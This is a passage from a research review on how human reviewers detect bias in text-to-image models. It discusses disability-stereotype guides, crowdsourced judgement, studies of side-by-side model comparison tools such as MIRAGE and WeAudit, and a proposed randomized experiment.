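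The guide made people less willing to use the stereotyped images. Among those who had only the guide, average willingness fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale. Willingness to use the images without stereotypes hardly changed. If the guide had only made people more suspicious, those ratings should have fallen too, so it seems to have raised sensitivity more than it lowered the criterion. The evidence is weak because each participant saw only two images without stereotypes. The guide did not significantly change ratings of how well the stereotyped images represented disability.

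The language model's comments had no significant effect on either rating. They missed every stereotype in 17 of the study's 50 images and reported a stereotype in two images that had none. Participants changed their ratings to match wrong comments more than half the time. A faulty assistant could therefore lead reviewers to agree on wrong ratings.

People who read the guide became less confident in their ability to judge the images. Mack and colleagues suggest that these readers may have been more confident before they understood how complicated the subject was. An auditor who gave more weight to confident reviewers could favour those who knew least about the subject.

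Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes a study of 344 people that tested an image generator that warned users about bias in their prompts and suggested more inclusive wording. Users who got this coaching reported more awareness of bias and more confidence in writing prompts than those who got none. They were also more frustrated, and the tool issued a warning about a request for "a cute toad". The researchers measured self-reported awareness, which could rise without users getting any better at telling biased pictures from unbiased ones.

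Recognising a stereotype does not always lead people to object to it. Many of Mack and colleagues' participants wanted the person in the picture to look disabled, and some were willing to use a stereotype to get that effect. One wrote that "the wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision". Another noticed that a woman's sad expression suggested a life defined by suffering but lowered the rating only from 6 to 5, so a reviewer like this would recognise the bias and still recommend the picture.

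The guide covered only stereotypes that people can see in a single image. Mack and colleagues started from 17 stereotypes identified in earlier research and left out those that appear only across a set of images, such as showing wheelchairs far more often than other signs of disability. Their result therefore does not show that a page of instruction would help reviewers notice skewed proportions. A guide for that purpose would need to include an instruction to count and a figure for comparison.

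### When amateurs compare as well as experts

Research on language learners' writing is more encouraging about untrained judges. In *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*, Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot (2024) found that comparisons by judges recruited through a crowdsourcing website could be almost as reliable as those of linguists, and agree almost as well with other measures of the texts. In *Comparative judgement for L2 writing assessment*, people who mostly lacked relevant experience compared texts that experts had already compared. Their judgements correlated strongly with the experts' and with earlier scores from a marking scheme. *Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings* (2025) also found similarities between expert raters and non-experts who compared essays in pairs.

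Amateurs may agree with experts but judge for different reasons. *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment* (2025) cautions that the evidence for using outsiders as judges largely concerns how well their results match other measures. For example, amateurs might produce much the same ranking by favouring longer texts, if better writers also tended to write more. These results also don't show that amateurs gain more from comparing than from rating.

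Untrained judges can probably match experts when both groups share an idea of what "better" means. For example, a fluent reader can often tell which of two learners writes better without studying a marking scheme. When the groups value different things, as the students and teachers did with the chemistry reports that Kelly and colleagues describe, untrained judges can be very consistent and still disagree with experts.

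The question "Which set has fewer women?" resembles the writing task, so untrained reviewers should answer it about as well as specialists. The question "Which set is more biased?" is closer to the chemistry task. Some questions also require knowledge that reviewers can't get by comparing images. One of Mack and colleagues' participants could not say whether the device on a deaf person's head was a realistic hearing aid. A second model's picture with a different device would have shown that the models differed, but not which device was realistic.

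### What lived experience adds

Lived experience is one source of that knowledge. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) describes focus groups with 25 people with disabilities, who recognised simplified images of disability that models produced repeatedly. The stereotypes in Mack and colleagues' later guide came largely from these groups, and people who lacked this knowledge then learned some of it from the guide. Training can therefore teach a standard to any number of reviewers, but somebody has to work it out first, and people with relevant experience are often best placed to do so.

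Experience also seems to make people notice particular harms. Chen and colleagues' Black participants often reported bias only when the unhappy faces were Black. If they had been readier to call any system biased, they should have reported it more often for the other sets too. They may have been better at seeing this pattern or may have needed less evidence to object to it, and the question about equal treatment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In Mack and colleagues' study, disabled participants tended to rate the stereotyped images lower than other participants did, both before and after any help, though there were too few of them for a statistical comparison.

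Reviewers with lived experience of one disability can still miss stereotypes about others, so they can benefit from training too. Two disabled participants gave the highest possible rating to an image that used a blindfold to show blindness, then changed it to the lowest once they recognised the stereotype. Another, who has chronic fatigue, at first found it hard to imagine a person with ALS, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles, going out in a suit. After reading the guide, she realised she had been expecting to see more signs of suffering.

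People with relevant experience also disagree with general guidance, sometimes with good reason. A woman with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a peaceful image because it showed none of the anger and stress she had experienced. When she generated one that did, the language model flagged it as evoking pity, but she disagreed. An auditor who treated the guidance as correct would have counted her judgement as a mistake.

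One response is to let the people concerned agree on a standard before the audit begins. Because no collectively negotiated standards existed, Tanase, You and Morrison (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, worked with three disability organisations for three months on a tool that helps communities define good representation. Reviewers from outside the community could then learn the agreed standard, much as participants in the pay studies learned who deserved a rise.

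Lived experience may help most with biases that all the compared models share, because comparing the models doesn't reveal them. Mack and colleagues mention a TikTok user who pointed out that Midjourney overwhelmingly drew autistic people as white men. The user was describing a skew across a set of images from a single model. If a second model had the same skew, a reviewer comparing the two could have found them equally good, but someone who knew a wider range of autistic people might still have noticed who was missing.

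## Studies that showed reviewers several models at once

Few researchers have shown people pictures from one image generator and then from several to find out what the extra models help them notice. The most direct evidence comes from two small studies of MIRAGE, published by its developers. The tool displays up to four models' images for the same prompt in one window.

### What MIRAGE's users noticed

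*MIRAGE* (Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the first study, which had five participants. Each started with the prompt "a fancy dinner party" and then wrote two more, which the researchers encouraged them to base on their backgrounds and identities. While the pictures were loading, participants explained their choice of prompt and said what they expected to see. They looked at eight pictures from one model and said whether anything was unexpected, then saw 32 pictures, eight from each of four models. Finally, the researchers asked whether seeing more models had helped participants identify potentially harmful details they had missed in the first model's pictures.

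One participant entered "An intern working in the city of Pittsburgh" and noted only that the first model's workers were all outdoors. With images from four models on the screen, the same participant noticed that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes, while lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes and carried keyboards and notebooks. Participants had expected the dinner party images to show white men. They noticed that all the tables were long and rectangular, a more Western style than the round tables common in Asian cultures.

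The second study, by Maldaner and colleagues, followed the same steps with fifteen participants aged 18 to 76. The paper repeats both examples and uses the same participant number for the person who wrote the Pittsburgh prompt, so the fifteen probably include the original five. The two studies are therefore best treated as one.

In their summary, Maldaner and colleagues say that most participants shifted their attention from individual pictures to general patterns once they saw all four models, but they name only four of the fifteen as reporting this. One of the four was "less likely to look at individual images" with several models on the screen. This shift should help reviewers notice a skew across a set, but could also make them miss a single demeaning picture.

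Participants also described the models as if they had personalities. They called Kandinsky 2.2 colourful and Latent Consistency cartoonish, and six of them thought Stable Diffusion got proportions wrong. Most of these remarks were about style, which is easier to compare than the mix of people in the pictures. The few remarks about diversity conflicted. Several participants praised SDXL-Lightning, the model everyone saw first, for its quality or variety, but one found it the least culturally diverse. Three noticed a lack of diversity in Latent Consistency's pictures, though one of them thought the consistency would be useful for illustrating a story.

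Another participant realised how good the first model was only after seeing the others. This looks like a contrast effect, though the participant was commenting on quality, not bias.

### What else could explain the results

These findings are what we would expect if comparing models helps people notice bias, but several other explanations fit them too.

The simplest explanation is that participants saw four times as many pictures. Suppose a quarter of the interns that a model draws have darker skin. A set of eight pictures then has a 37% chance of including one such intern or none, which is too few to reveal a pattern in what they wear. With 32 pictures from the same model, that chance falls to about 0.1%. The participant who wrote the Pittsburgh prompt might have noticed the clothes just as well in a larger grid from the first model.

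*Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier case study in which a researcher who audits public algorithms used a tool to search a large collection of pictures from a single model, Stable Diffusion. The researcher looked up prompts containing "scientist" and found that every picture showed a man. Seeing dozens of examples at once made the researcher more confident that the pattern was systematic and not a fluke of one prompt.

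The full grid also gave MIRAGE's participants a second look at eight pictures they had already studied and answered questions about. Deng and colleagues found that a second look alone can be enough for people to notice a harm. Some users of WeAudit, their auditing website, recognised one only when they went back through the list of prompts they had already tried.

Every participant saw images from SDXL-Lightning alone before seeing the full grid, because it was the fastest model. The final question in the first study also invited people to think of something new, and some may have said yes just to be helpful. The evidence consists of participants' own accounts, and the researchers did not check whether the reported patterns recurred in new images, so the number of false reports is unknown.

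A mixed grid can show a bias that none of its models has. Suppose model A draws six of its eight interns with darker skin and puts three quarters of its interns in construction clothes, whatever their skin colour. Model B draws two of its eight interns with darker skin and puts a quarter of its interns in construction clothes, again whatever their skin colour. Across all sixteen pictures, an average of five of the eight darker-skinned interns wear construction clothes, but only three of the eight lighter-skinned ones do. A reviewer looking at the whole grid would see a link between skin colour and clothes that neither model produces. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues do not report whether the pattern in the Pittsburgh pictures held within each model, or whether it appeared in the first model's eight pictures.

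Contrast between models does not easily explain why participants noticed the dinner tables, because the tables were alike in all the outputs. Seeing more pictures may have made the sameness obvious, or participants may have paid attention to the furniture only on a second look. Some presumably also knew about round tables from their own lives, since seven of the fifteen people in the second study gave their ethnicity as Asian. The example counts against the prediction that a side-by-side display hides biases that all the models share. It suggests that people can notice a shared bias if they have their own standard to compare the pictures with.

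Including several models did add information in this case, because rectangular tables from four models suggest that the problem is not limited to one model. But an auditor could also learn how common a bias is by testing the models one after another.

The results may also be out of date. All four models were available by 2024, and many of the participants' comments were about faults such as distorted proportions. If newer models make fewer such mistakes, reviewers may have more attention left for bias, or they may find polished pictures easier to accept.

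### Later and larger studies

Maldaner and colleagues proposed large controlled experiments to measure how much a side-by-side display improves bias detection. They do not seem to have published any. MIRAGE's project page, *Compare Text-To-Image Models Side by Side*, lists only the two papers.

Three of the same researchers worked on a more controlled study of a different tool. In *Vipera* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 24 people with experience of AI auditing used three versions of an auditing tool to examine a single model, Stable Diffusion XL, spending 15 minutes with each version. The full version included a diagram of what the pictures contained, charts of features such as gender, and suggestions from a language model. Participants rated their own performance higher with the full version than with the basic one. The study varied the help they got, not the number of models, so it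 shows only that auditors can be supported in other ways.

This study also used a fixed order, with the basic version first and the full one last. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had already used the full version might judge the basic one by what it lacked. But a fixed order does not always favour the last version. A few participants said that new insights became harder to find in later sessions because they had already explored the model so thoroughly. The same could have happened with MIRAGE, so its fixed order may have made the four-model display look better or worse than it was. Showing each display to a different group would avoid the problem.

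*BAFIS* reports the largest collection of side-by-side judgements about bias. Over one month, visitors to a website made 459 comparisons between two randomly chosen models, with up to four pictures from each. They voted separately on bias, image quality and how well the pictures matched the prompt. The table shows the Elo ratings from the 251 comparisons with English prompts, where a higher rating for bias means voters considered the model less biased.

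| Model | Rating for bias | Rating for image quality | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6.1 | 1030 | 1032 | 70% |
| DALL-E 3 | 1024 | 919 | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1015 | 994 | 68% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 978 | 1077 | 87% |
| Playground v2.5 | 953 | 978 | 91% |

Voters gave the two models that produced the most white faces the worst rankings for bias. These rankings did not simply follow image quality, since FLUX.1-dev came first for quality but fourth for bias, while DALL-E 3 came last for quality but second for bias. Style therefore seems less likely to distract reviewers from bias when an auditor asks about the two separately.

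The voters were much worse at telling the top three apart. DALL-E 3 drew far fewer white faces than Midjourney and had a more even mix of men and women, yet its rating was six points lower. On the usual Elo scale, even the 15-point gap between Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 means voters would prefer Midjourney only about 52% of the time. This is not surprising with four pictures per model. The study had no group that judged one model at a time, so it cannot show whether comparing models helped.

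*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) presents CompCon, a program that compares models by looking for features that one draws more often than another. On the same prompts, OpenBias, a program that examines one model at a time, missed differences such as wet streets and flames. It identified age and gender biases but did not propose a finer one that CompCon found, about women wearing glasses. The programs also work in different ways, so comparing two models may not be the reason CompCon found what OpenBias missed. Some of the differences, such as wet streets, are not biases against anyone. The researchers regard the two kinds of audit as complementary.

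### Comparing prompts instead of models

WeAudit provides more evidence about comparison, but its users compared pictures that one model made from different prompts. Deng and colleagues recruited 45 students at an American university. After a ten-minute introduction, the students spent 40 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion 2.0 on their own, then could use the site's discussion forum for three weeks. They filed 164 reports, of which 74% involved comparing pictures from different prompts.

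One student thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" seemed fine, but then compared them with the pictures for "Indian people" and saw that the Pakistani pictures were of much lower quality. The student reported this as unfair to people from Pakistan. The low quality had been hard to judge without a second set for comparison.

The 74% does not show that comparing prompts is a better way to find harms. Users spent an average of 83% of their auditing time on the comparison page, so comparison accounted for a larger share of the time than of the reports. This calculation is rough because two sets take longer to examine than one, and some users made comparisons through their list of past prompts instead. But the study had no single-prompt group, so it cannot show how many of the harms users would have found without comparing prompts.

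Users may also have learned to compare prompts from the site's 50 worked examples, which included "A politician giving a speech" beside "A politician's secretary giving a speech". Users who viewed more examples filed more reports per prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), and those who viewed many often submitted close variations on the examples.

Deng and colleagues had 84 crowd workers check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter found the pictures harmful. This is a useful test of whether a report makes sense, but even a sensible report may describe a pattern that appeared by chance in a few pictures.

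Even so, the student's comparison tested something that a comparison between models cannot. Let $q_A(g)$ be the share of good-quality pictures that model A produces for group $g$. The model's unequal treatment of the two groups is

$$U_A = q_A(\text{Indian}) - q_A(\text{Pakistani})$$

If model A is careless with every prompt, this lowers both terms equally and drops out. The standard is also easy to agree on, because there is no good reason for pictures of one nationality to be worse, so $U_A$ should be zero. Comparing two models on the same prompt gives $q_A(\text{Pakistani}) - q_B(\text{Pakistani})$, which measures which model draws Pakistanis better and leaves out how either one draws anybody else. Some invented figures show how misleading that can be:

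| Good-quality pictures | "Indian people" | "Pakistani people" | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | None |

A reviewer who compares the models on "Pakistani people" will see no difference. On "Indian people", model A will look better, even though it is the one that treats the groups unequally. Comparing the two prompts within each model gives the right answer for both models. If every model on the market drew Pakistanis worse than Indians, this method would also reveal that bias, while comparing models on one prompt would not.

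The method needs a pair of prompts that deserve equal treatment. Prompts that name different countries clearly deserve equal picture quality, but the clothes or buildings shown may reasonably differ. The method also works less well for "a doctor", which names no group, because comparing pictures of doctors with pictures of nurses won't show how many of the doctors should be women.

People can compare whole sets of pictures from different prompts fairly consistently. In *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025), participants saw two prompts with 15 pictures each and chose the set that looked less biased in whatever the prompt had left open. They never judged one set alone. One prompt in each pair was random, and the other came from a program that searches for prompts that make a model produce very similar pictures. A majority considered the program's prompt less biased in only four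 of 40 questions. Participants' choices also correlated 0.71 with the difference between the program's bias scores for the two prompts. However, the biases the program found included a dog that always played on grass, so participants were judging sameness more than unfairness to a group.

### Checking whether a reported bias is real

*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewers' reports on new pictures, which MIRAGE and WeAudit did not do. Three experts used a tool called ViBEx to examine 50 pictures of women and 50 of men from Stable Diffusion 3, and listed 20 possible biases. The researchers then generated 1,000 new pictures and used software to classify the people in them. These pictures confirmed some of the reports, for example that people the model drew as "happy" were mostly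 men. They did not confirm most of the features that the experts had linked to women by comparing the two original sets.

The unconfirmed reports may still have been right, because the experts and the check measured different things. The experts had looked at whether, for example, women in the pictures were young more often than men were. The check generated pictures of young people and counted the women. Suppose 80% of the people a model draws are men, and 40% of its women and 20% of its men look young. Its women look young twice as often as its men, yet two thirds of the young people it draws are men. Eschner and colleagues likewise suspect that their model's general tendency to draw men explains most of the mismatch. Anyone who wants to count false reports therefore has to decide exactly what each report claims before checking it.

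### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment could test the explanations for MIRAGE's results by randomly assigning reviewers to five displays. In each display, reviewers would judge the test model, labelled "Model 1".

| Display | Pictures on the screen |
|---|---|
| Small | 8 from the test model |
| Large | 32 from the test model |
| Mixed | 8 from the test model and 8 from each of three other models |
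| Mislabelled | 32 from the test model, labelled as 8 from each of four models |
| Reference | 8 from the test model and 24 from a reference panel with a known, agreed mix |

The researchers would need to know which test models are biased. They could generate a large pool of pictures of scientists, label the men and women by hand, and build artificial models that sample from the pool in fixed proportions. Scientists are convenient because women make up 48% of scientists in the American workforce, so the workforce standard and an even split nearly coincide. Half the test models would show women 50% of the time and count as unbiased, while the other half would show them 25% of the time.

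Each reviewer would see only one kind of display and answer the same neutral question, such as "Does Model 1 underrepresent any group?", whether or not the display included other models. For each kind of display, the researchers would calculate the reviewers' sensitivity, $d'$, and response criterion from the rate of hits on biased models and the rate of false alarms on unbiased ones.

Comparing the large display with the small one would show how much the extra pictures help. Someone who counts perfectly and uses the best cut-off can tell these biased and unbiased models apart 77% of the time from eight pictures and 93% from 32. A study like MIRAGE could wrongly attribute all of that improvement to seeing the other models.

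The large and mislabelled displays contain the same pictures, so any difference in how reviewers judge them must come from the labels and the way they divide up the screen. If reviewers describe distinct personalities for the four imaginary models, they are seeing differences that do not exist. The mislabelled display also looks just like the output of four models with the same bias, so it is a good test of whether people can notice a shared bias.

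The mixed display has the same layout and labels as the mislabelled one, but its models actually differ. If reviewers have a higher $d'$ with the mixed display than with the mislabelled one, contrast between models helps. The result will depend on which models appear beside the test model, so the researchers should vary them. A skewed model should be easier to spot beside three balanced models than beside three more skewed ones. Reviewers might also wrongly report an unbiased model as biased if it appears beside three that draw 75% women.

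The reference display would test whether reviewers need to see other models at all. If they do as well with it as with the mixed display, an auditor who has an agreed standard could show them that standard instead of other models.

A few additions would test the remaining explanations. The researchers could show some reviewers with the small display the same eight pictures again and let them revise their answers, to measure the effect of a second look. They could plant one demeaning picture in some of the sets to find out whether large grids make people overlook individual pictures. Reviewers could describe in their own words anything they found unfair. Coders who didn't know which display each reviewer had seen could then count how many planted biases and how many others the reviewer reported.

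The experiment would not have to be enormous. It would need about 88 reviewers per display, or 440 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in typical sensitivity ($d'$) from 1.0 to 1.3 between two displays, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. This assumes that each reviewer judges ten biased and ten unbiased models, and that reviewers' true sensitivities vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. Correcting for several comparisons would increase the number. Ding and colleagues recruited 291 people for their study of blended portraits, and Jakob and colleagues had about 1,700 across their five studies of pay decisions.
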